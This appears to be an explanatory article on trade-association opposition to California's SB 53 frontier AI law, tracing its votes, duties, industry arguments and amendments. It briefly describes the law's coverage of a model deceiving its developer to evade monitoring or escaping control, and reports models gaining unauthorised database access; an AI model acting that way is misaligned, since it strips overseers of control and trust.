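# Trade-group opposition to California's SB 53 and the push for federal preemption

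## The bill, the trade groups and the positions they took

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law that requires companies training the most advanced artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Three technology trade associations opposed the bill or demanded changes to it: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Chamber of Progress and TechNet. Some of the companies the law regulates viewed it more favorably than the associations did.

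### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024 and would have gone much further. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a September 11 hearing on SB 53, the earlier bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a California-only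 approach "may well be warranted" but had to be based on evidence. To gather that evidence, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, of June 17, 2025, endorsed no bill, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* acknowledges, but argued for a policy of "trust, but verify".

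Both bills define the models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations in total, although the committee's analysis at one point describes it as operations per second. A processor performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such processors would take about four months. The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk at a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous capabilities, but these are hard to measure in advance, so they use training compute, which a developer can count, as a proxy.

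The bill took nearly nine months to move through the Legislature. The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracking record.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
| May 28 | Senate passes an early version | 37–0 |
| July 8 | Wiener expands it into a transparency bill | |
| July 16 | Assembly privacy committee approves it with amendments | 10–0 |
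| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–1 |
| September 5 | Assembly makes the last amendments | |
| September 11 | Assembly privacy committee approves the final text | 12–1 |
| September 12 | Assembly passes it | 59–7 |
| September 13 | Senate accepts the Assembly's version | 29–8 |
| September 29 | Newsom signs it | |

Two of these tallies vary between records. LegiScan's history lists the July 16 vote as 9–0, but its roll call lists it as 10–0. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) put the Assembly's floor vote at 45–7 late on September 12, but noted that the roll call was not yet available.

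When the Senate voted unanimously for SB 53 in May, the bill dealt with whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July, when he rewrote the bill around the working group's report. His office announced the change the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Senators first voted on the disclosure rules in the early hours of September 13, and eight voted no.

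### What the law requires

SB 53 places some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

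Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A frontier developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

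The law defines such an incident narrowly. Only if death or injury results does the definition cover loss of control over a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law also forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the disclosure rules.

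A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must explain, among other things, which capability thresholds the company watches for, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights.

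SB 53 sets no safety standard that a framework must meet, so a company could in principle publish a weak framework. But it must comply with what it has written, and the state can now punish it for breaking what used to be a voluntary promise. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

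The Attorney General enforces these rules through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have legal duties but do not face those fines. Wiener's office stressed that the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In September 2026, Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

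### The three associations

CCIA, founded in 1972, is the oldest of the three. It is based in Washington, with an office in Brussels, and AI safety is a small part of its work. In the autumn of 2025 it was also lobbying on semiconductor tariffs, European telecoms fees and American satellite rules. TechNet, founded in 1997, is a network of technology executives with lobbyists in Washington and state capitals. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, launched Chamber of Progress in 2021, and the group presents itself as the industry's centre-left voice. In its letter on SB 53, it wrote of "a more inclusive society in which all people benefit from technological advances".

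Companies fund all three groups, but it is harder to establish which AI developers were paying in September 2025. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press the day after the signing, described the reactions of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI and reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress counted "some of those companies" as members, without specifying which companies belonged to which group. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* named Amazon, Google and Meta in a sentence that covered both Chamber of Progress and another group, the Consumer Technology Association. These reports are decent evidence that large AI developers helped fund the opposition, but weak evidence that any one company belonged to a particular group. BSA, a software trade association outside the three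 that also opposed SB 53, provides the clearest link between developers and an opponent of the bill, because its letter included a full member list with both OpenAI and Microsoft on it.

### Registered positions

Groups that lobby the California Legislature register formal positions on bills, which committee staff list in their analyses. A group that registers "oppose" wants the bill defeated, while one that registers "oppose unless amended" opposes the bill as written but names changes that could end its opposition.

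Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright and asked legislators to vote no. CCIA and TechNet signed joint letters with the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main general business lobby. In July, the CalChamber coalition wrote that it could not support the bill "in its current form" but expected that amendments could resolve its concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the groups' positions for the July 16 hearing, eight days after the bill was expanded, and listed the same positions in its September 11 analysis.

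Senate staff warned in the September analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September 5 amendments. This does not affect CCIA and TechNet, which discuss the September 5 text by date in their joint letter, thank the bill's author for "meaningful improvements" and still ask for more. They therefore remained conditionally opposed to the text that became law. The evidence for Chamber of Progress is weaker, because the letter that Senate staff printed on September 12 is word for word the one that Assembly staff had printed in July. It reliably shows the group's view of the July bill but is only a rough guide to its view of the final text.

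The Senate's floor analysis lists every opponent under one heading, which makes CCIA and TechNet look like outright opponents. It leaves Chamber of Progress off the list but reprints the group's letter a few pages later. Press coverage also tended to drop the distinction between outright and conditional opposition. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, for instance, named TechNet and CalChamber among the groups that "opposed" the bill, which is true but omits that both had offered terms.

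### Did they ask for a veto?

Lima-Strong reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress "railed against the measure" and called on Newsom to veto it. If so, CCIA had moved from negotiating over the bill to trying to stop it. But no veto letter on SB 53 from CCIA, Chamber of Progress or TechNet has been found, and CCIA's own statements are hard to reconcile with the report.

Two weeks after the signing, CCIA published a comparison of frontier AI bills, *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). In it, two CCIA state policy managers wrote that the group had joined a coalition letter opposing SB 53 and had sent "a veto request letter" on New York's bill, the RAISE Act. They mentioned no veto request for SB 53, though CCIA asked Newsom to veto other bills that autumn. On September 19, CCIA (2025) led a coalition that asked him to veto AB 1064, a bill on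 children and AI. On October 13, CCIA (2025) was still pressing for vetoes of AB 1064 and SB 771, but it said only that it "remains concerned" about the cumulative effect on innovation of SB 53, which was by then law.

The year before, the groups had made their veto requests publicly. Chamber of Progress signed the coalition letter announced in its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), and CCIA's website carries the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). A different association, the Consumer Technology Association, wrote to Newsom on August 12, a month before SB 53 passed, and asked him to veto it and four other bills if they reached him unchanged (CTA, 2025). CCIA or Chamber of Progress may have made the same request privately or in a letter that neither posted. At present, the only evidence that they asked for a veto of SB 53 is a single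 journalist's report, and their registered positions are better supported.

### Why members and associations parted ways

Days before the final votes on SB 53, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first major developer to endorse the bill. In its support letter, the company said the bill would mostly "formalize practices" that were common among frontier developers, since it and several rivals already published safety policies and detailed reports on their models. It also argued that without a law, companies might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. Anthropic would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them.

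Neither Meta nor OpenAI had openly championed the bill, Lima-Strong noted, citing Politico. But after Newsom signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased that the law opened a path towards "harmonization with the federal government".

A trade association answers to all its members, so it can oppose a bill that one of them accepts. Few technology companies train models using more than 10^26 operations. Many more build products on other companies' models, or worry about what a first state law will lead to elsewhere, and they may see a rule that is only a small burden for Anthropic as a bad precedent. The developers also disagreed among themselves. In its July letter, under a heading on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", the CalChamber coalition warned legislators against giving some companies a competitive advantage. Chamber of Progress says in its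 standing description of itself that its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions.

A less flattering explanation is that a company can let its trade association fight a bill and then welcome the law in its own name, with little harm to its reputation. The timing of Meta's and OpenAI's praise is consistent with that, but also with a change of mind. BSA, which listed OpenAI as a member, attacked the bill in August, and the bill had changed slightly by the time OpenAI welcomed it at the end of September.

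## The arguments against the bill

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to the bill in joint letters in July and September 2025, and Chamber of Progress sent a separate letter in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the July letters in its analysis of the July 8 text and the later joint letter in its September analysis, with some passages cut. The CalChamber coalition mostly asked for wording changes, while Chamber of Progress objected to the bill's whole approach and sometimes to wording that was not in the bill.

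### Developer size and model risk

In both letters, the coalition mainly objected that SB 53 sorts developers by size when it should sort models by risk. It argued that small companies can also build powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example. Newsom's working group had used the same example in its June report, where it called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". The group wrote that such thresholds could miss small companies with influential models and catch large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. In July the committee nonetheless added a revenue test, citing the working group's doubts about training compute as its reason.

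The caution applies only partly to SB 53, though, because a company's duties depend first on whether it trains a frontier model and then on its revenue. A carmaker with huge sales and a small chatbot has no duties, while a startup with no revenue that trains a frontier model has the lighter set of duties. The coalition overlooked such startups in its September letter, where it wrote that the bill covered frontier models "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

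DeepSeek is also an awkward example to use against SB 53's revenue test, because its R1 system would fall outside the law even without that test. The company has published the size of the model underlying R1 (37 billion parameters active at a time) and the amount of text it trained on (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments). Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, the usual way to estimate training compute, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the law's compute threshold. The committee nonetheless listed R1 among its examples of frontier models.

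The coalition also attacked the compute threshold in July. It argued that counting operations doesn't measure what a model can do and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. It quoted the working group's view that compute thresholds, if used at all, "may function best when used as an initial filter". It left out the next sentence, which said compute may still be the most attractive of the cost-based measures because dataset size and spending are hard to compare between developers. SB 53 does use compute as an initial filter. Its second filter, company revenue, is the weak one because it gives no indication of what a company's models can do.

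Chamber of Progress wanted a threshold based on capabilities, deployment context and use. In the same letter, it complained that the bill might miss smaller models that pose real risks and that its safety protocols would burden startups. These complaints are in tension, since a law that covers small developers of risky models must burden some small developers. A good capability test would ease the tension by exempting harmless models, whoever made them. But a small company would have to run that test on its own model to learn whether the law applied to it.

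Neither group proposed a capability threshold. The coalition suggested that the bill could anticipate future national or international benchmarks, and it opposed letting the Attorney General change the bill's scope without the Legislature. It also urged legislators "not [to] capture all big foundational models". Its requests would probably have exempted some large models without covering any small ones.

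The warning about startups was weak. The July 8 text applied only to developers of models above the compute threshold, and the bill's findings put those developers' spending at hundreds of millions of dollars. Because that text had no revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with no products would have been subject to all the duties, but few people would consider such a laboratory a small business.

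### The $100 million threshold

Chamber of Progress also criticised SB 53 for an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that ignored the changing price of compute. The July 8 text set its compute threshold in operations, not dollars, so the threshold did not depend on price.

SB 1047 had used a similar figure, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The committee's July amendments also included a $100 million figure, but for annual revenue. The letter's wording seems to refer to the spring version of SB 53, which was mainly a whistleblower bill. Chamber of Progress wrote that the threshold determined "eligibility for protections", which fits a whistleblower bill but makes little sense for one about published safety protocols. The group also noted that the amended bill had replaced the spring version's "critical risk" with "catastrophic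 risk", so it most likely updated an earlier letter and missed this passage.

The mistake invalidates the point about prices. The broader objection, that the resources used to train a model are a poor guide to how dangerous it is, applies equally to the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Training compute in 2026

The coalition warned in July 2025 that the threshold could become obsolete quickly, and events since then have strengthened that objection. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which puts them below the threshold.

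The effect on SB 53 depends on how the law counts computing operations. Under a rule the committee added in July, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the result is not a frontier model. If it then uses another 2 × 10^25 on an improved version, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model.

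This rule probably does not bring most of the Claude models back under the law. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a social media clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run. The rule could still matter if Anthropic counts versions separately where the law would add them together.

Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. A company of its size needs only one frontier model to qualify, and Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who commented on backslashN's post, makes the plausible guess that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10^26 operations. The table shows which duties would apply to a model below that threshold.

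| Duty | Developer has also trained a frontier model | Developer has never trained one |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | None for this model | None |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers need one, but it need not cover this model | None |
| Critical incident reports | Voluntary for this model | None |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers only, and only for frontier models | None |
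| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Cover breaches of the law and dangers from frontier models | None |

A company can therefore release one of the most capable models in the world without having to disclose anything about it under SB 53. If the company has never trained a larger model, it has no obligations under the bill, however high its revenue. The coalition was right that the threshold is weak, but the natural remedy is a broader law, which neither group was asking for.

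The Legislature planned for the definitions to become outdated. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how easily this can be determined, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute is more predictable than capabilities, because a developer can budget operations in advance but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do. But compute is harder for outsiders to check than lawmakers may have hoped. Nesov lowered his guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models after the company's disclosure. The call for comments on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page closed on June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's article appeared.

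### The meaning of catastrophic risk

Chamber of Progress called the definition of "catastrophic risk" vague and speculative. It attributed the words "materially likely" to the definition, but the July 8 text used the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". That text set clear thresholds for severity (more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) but none for probability, so a developer could not tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance was "material". The group also rightly objected that the bill gave no technical criteria for a model evading human control.

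Its dismissal of such risks as hypothetical is now less convincing. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is implementing the law, notes that models have since exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Those incidents fall far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

The coalition made a sharper argument about marginal risk. The working group had urged policymakers to consider whether AI models add to the risks people already accept from older technologies, such as search engines. Yet the July 8 text counted the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, and plenty of ordinary software can assist in a cyberattack. The committee replied that the listed capabilities had all required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. It wrote that a search engine might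 lead someone to information about a deadly pathogen, while a model could guide them through making one. This answers the objection well for weapons, where the bill required "expert-level assistance", but poorly for cyberattacks, where it set no minimum level of assistance.

The coalition then overreached by suggesting that the definition leave out cyber threats altogether, although the working group had named AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was growing. After amendments narrowed the definition, the printed parts of the September letter no longer made the argument from marginal risk.

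### Disclosure and security

The July 8 version of the bill required developers to describe their testing, safeguards and protection of model weights "in specific detail". The coalition compared this to a bank publishing the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards. It also feared that a company would feel bound to a published safeguard after a better one became available. Chamber of Progress added that even explaining a redaction could expose business secrets.

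The bill already addressed much of this criticism. Developers could redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and they had to explain a redaction only as far as those concerns allowed. They could change a safety protocol if they published the new version with a justification within 30 days. The phrase "specific detail" was still risky, because a cautious company would have had to guess how much redaction the Attorney General would accept.

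In September the coalition criticized the requirement that large developers send confidential summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services. It called reporting every three months unnecessary but did not mention that a developer could set another reasonable schedule. It also worried that the summaries could be stolen, which was a valid concern. An office that holds several companies' risk assessments is an attractive target, and the bill's limits on staff access and public records requests would not stop a competent hacker.

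The coalition also claimed that the working group "warns against this level of disclosure", but the passage it quoted does not support this. The working group wrote that developers can safely publish general details about risks but should take care with specific details about concrete vulnerabilities. The disclosure at issue is a confidential summary for one state office, which is very different from publishing a vulnerability.

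The coalition quoted the report accurately but selectively. The working group also called transparency the foundation for understanding how developers manage risk, and cited the tobacco industry's concealment of its own research as a warning. It favoured mandatory incident reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, and considered third-party risk assessment "essential". The coalition, by contrast, asked legislators in July to drop the new transparency report and accept existing model cards, documents companies publish when they release a model. The committee found that these cards varied widely in detail.

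### Changes by other companies

Companies often modify models trained by others, and a developer that publicly releases its model weights cannot see or stop what others do with them. The coalition argued that an original developer could not report incidents involving systems it did not control. In September it asked for a clear statement that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model.

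The fear of liability was mostly misplaced, since SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when a developer discovers an incident. But if someone strips the safeguards from an open model and uses it in a deadly attack, and the original developer reads about it in the news, the September text leaves unclear whether the incident still concerns that developer's model.

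The coalition's amendment would have settled the question by exempting the original developer, but then nobody would have had to report the attack. Under the bill, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a small company that fine-tunes an open frontier model does not qualify.

### Whistleblowers

The coalition's position on whistleblowers hardened over the summer. In July it wanted safeguards against abuse and objected to the bill calling contractors "employees", but was willing to protect them as "covered persons". In September it argued that existing law was enough and that special rules for one industry would cause confusion.

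The working group had already identified the flaw in this argument. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy might create a danger without breaking any law. Many existing protections apply only to reports of lawbreaking, and the coalition itself wrote that they were "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal". The coalition cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an example of existing protection, but that law protects people who report fraud at public companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were private in 2025.

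SB 53 gives employees some protection even without its special whistleblower rules. It legally requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so California's general whistleblower law should protect an employee who reports a violation to the authorities. The special rules matter most when an employee sees a serious danger but the company has broken no rule. The coalition fairly objected that researchers disagree about which experiments are risky and that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation. This uncertainty is also a problem for employees, who may not know whether the law protects them until after they have spoken.

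### Deadlines and penalties

The coalition accepted that 15 days might be a reasonable time to report an incident but wanted more flexibility, because a company may not know all the facts by then. But the report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The coalition did not acknowledge that the September 5 text let developers amend a report as they learned more. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators had passed allowed only 72 hours.

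The coalition had a better case on penalties. It objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and repeated its July request for a right to cure, a period of at least 60 days in which a company could correct a violation before the state penalised it. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. But the September text did not guarantee a company that published a document late any chance to correct the violation, although an earlier draft had allowed 30 days for minor violations.

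A right to cure makes sense for a late document, because the public gets the document and the state avoids a lawsuit. It works badly for incident reports. Under a blanket right to cure, a developer could hide an incident, wait to see whether the state found out, and then file the report within 60 days and pay nothing.

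## What the amendments changed

SB 53 gained its toughest provisions in July 2025 and lost several of them within two months. On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee added independent audits and fines of up to $10 million. By September 5 the audits had been removed and the maximum fine had been cut to $1 million. The trade groups got much of what they had requested in writing, but some of the biggest concessions were not requested in the letters that committee staff printed.

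The four relevant versions of the bill are the July 8 text, the committee's July 16 amendments, the September 5 text and the law Newsom signed. The last two are identical, since LegiScan records no amendment after September 5. LegiScan's history of SB 53 ends with the signing, so any amendment passed in 2026 would appear under a different bill.

### Requests and outcomes

The table compares the main requests in the joint letters from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet with successive versions of SB 53. The July wording comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive.

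| Request | July 8 | July 16 | September 5 and enacted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base coverage on model risk, not developer size | Compute only | Compute and $100 million revenue | Compute, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Refused |
| Stop the Attorney General from redefining coverage | Power to redefine by regulation | Same | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | Granted |
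| Narrow the definition of dangerous capabilities | Includes assisting in a cyberattack | Same | Cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Mostly granted |
| Require less detail in safety protocols | "Specific detail" | Same, plus capability thresholds | Description of the company's approach | Granted |
| Accept existing model cards | Separate report | Same, with more content | A card counts if it has the required information | Mostly granted |
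| Punish only intentional or reckless false statements | No intent test | Same | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly granted |
| Allow flexibility in incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same, but companies may amend reports | Partly granted |
| Widen the grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, security, safety, compliance with other laws | Same | Same | Refused |
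| Limit duties for models modified downstream | No explicit limit | Same | Same | Refused |
| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | None | 30 days for a first minor violation | None | Refused |
| Stop classing contractors as employees | Contractors protected | Same | Contractors not protected | Granted, and more |
| Drop the special whistleblower rules (September) | Special rules | Same | Narrower special rules | Refused |

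Chamber of Progress did not get its capability-based threshold either.

The definition of catastrophic risk is the best evidence that the letters shaped the text. In July the coalition asked for the bill to exclude, among other things, publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", which is probably a slip for federal operations. The September text excludes information already available in similar form, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful activity of the federal government. The coalition had also objected to counting harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the final definition counts only a single incident. But extortion, theft by false pretence and cyberattacks, which the coalition also wanted excluded, can still qualify.

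For transparency reports, the coalition wanted companies to rely on model cards, with a high-level summary of their evaluations and any third-party involvement. The law requires roughly that of large developers. They no longer have to explain why they decided to release a model, or disclose how much access outside evaluators had before release and what restrictions those evaluators worked under. Readers may therefore be unable to tell a thorough outside evaluation from a rushed one.

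The compromise on false statements is stricter than the test of intent the coalition wanted. Under that test, an executive who sincerely but carelessly tells the public that a model is safe would escape punishment. The enacted exception protects that executive only if the statement was also reasonable.

The final text leaves out contractors, which is more than the coalition asked for, since it had been willing to protect them under a different term. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this removes protection from auditors and red-teamers, the outside testers who try to make a model misbehave. The special rules now cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The rules still cover dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including models below the compute threshold.

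The coalition's request about downstream changes also had a small effect. The September text makes it clearer that a company modifying a model does not count computing done by someone else towards its own total. That helps the modifying company, but the text still sets no explicit limit on the original developer's duties.

### Narrower coverage

One amendment narrowed which models a large developer's safety protocol must cover. The July text required the protocol to cover all the developer's general-purpose models or explain how it excluded those that posed no material catastrophic risk. The September text covers only models above the compute threshold. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that threshold. Under the July text, the company would have had to include those models or publicly justify leaving them out. The coalition had complained about having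 to justify such exclusions.

The July text would also have let the state respond to such changes faster. The Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, as long as the definition still applied to well-resourced companies at the frontier. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations, so changing the definition now requires a new bill. Some senators may have missed this amendment. A few hours before they voted, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted an old statement from Wiener's office saying that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope.

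The September text also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and did nothing visible with them, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state. The September text also removed the committee's requirement to report the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The coalition had asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers", but the theft of weights is not a vague trigger, and none of the printed letters included a proposal to limit reporting to thefts that caused death or injury.

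The amendments also dropped a requirement, present in both July texts, that large developers publish assessments of the models they use internally. The law instead requires confidential summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. The state's annual public report covers incidents but not these summaries.

Some changes went against the companies. The September text requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks as well as implement them, and to review them every year. It also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

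### Independent audits

On July 16, the privacy committee added an audit requirement to the July 8 text, citing the working group's support for third-party assessment and the audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act. From 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had substantially followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have identified any part of the protocol too unclear to check, and sent the Attorney General a short summary. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis for an August 20 hearing, still includes the requirement, but it was removed from the bill by September 5.

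The objections to the audits had merit. Commenters on the working group's draft report had warned that few established standards existed for evaluating AI models and that outside evaluators struggled to get access to the models. The committee had tried to address this by giving the auditing industry four years to grow. Later amendments dropped the audit requirement altogether, although legislators could have delayed it further or limited it to the largest companies.

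Without audits, the Attorney General will mostly have to rely on employees, serious incidents and the companies' own documents to learn that a company has broken its framework. The loss of protection for contractors therefore matters more, because an outside tester may be the first to notice a violation. But dropping the audits has had no effect so far, and the Legislature could restore them before 2030.

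### Penalties and the right to cure

The maximum penalty fell tenfold from $10 million, a figure that had applied only to repeated violations of the most serious kind. The committee added that figure on July 16, along with lower limits for all other violations. The July 8 text had left the amount blank, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* describes the $10 million penalty as being "in the original draft".

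| Violation by a large developer | July 16 maximum | Enacted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

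For most violations, the maximum penalty stayed the same or rose. A late document is no longer subject to a $10,000 limit, though a court is unlikely to impose anything near $1 million for one because the law still ties each penalty to the severity of the violation.

The amendment that removed the penalty tiers also removed the 30-day right to cure. That right had applied only to a company's first violation in the lowest tier, and publishing a late document within the 30 days would have cancelled the penalty. The committee's list of changes since July includes the lower maximum penalty but not the loss of the cure period. So when the coalition complained in September about $1 million fines for paperwork errors, it was objecting to the result of an amendment that staff had presented as a concession.

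### A company with $200 million in revenue

The committee had added the $100 million revenue threshold in July to spare smaller startups. Raising it to $500 million mattered most to companies with revenue between the two figures. For example, a company that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the compute threshold, and had $200 million in revenue last year, including its affiliates' revenue, would be above the old revenue threshold but below the new one.

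| | July 16 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| Safety protocol or framework | Must publish and implement one | None required |
| Report on releasing a model | Risk assessments, results and reasons for release | Basic facts, such as intended uses |
| Risk assessments from internal use | Must publish them | No duty to publish or submit them |
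| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Attorney General | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Civil penalties for breaking these rules | Up to $10 million | None |

Under the July 16 text, this company could have faced a $1 million penalty for deliberately hiding an incident that put lives at risk, even for a first violation. It would still be violating the enacted law, but would face no fine under it.

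A company with the same model but only $50 million in revenue would have had the full duties under the bill as it stood on July 8, none after July 16, and the lighter set after the September amendments. Those amendments therefore weakened the bill for mid-sized developers but strengthened it for the smallest ones.

### Who caused the changes

Committee staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". They did not say whose concerns, and the opponents also included BSA, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the same amendments but gives no reason for them.

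At the September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also credited negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, and said the final bill had grown out of feedback from experts, industry and academics. Neither said at the hearing who had asked for which change.

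The timing is also hard to reconstruct, because the staff's list combines amendments the Appropriations Committee approved on August 29 with others the Assembly adopted on September 5. Wiener's summary of the September 5 changes did not mention audits or contractors, so those concessions may date from the earlier set.

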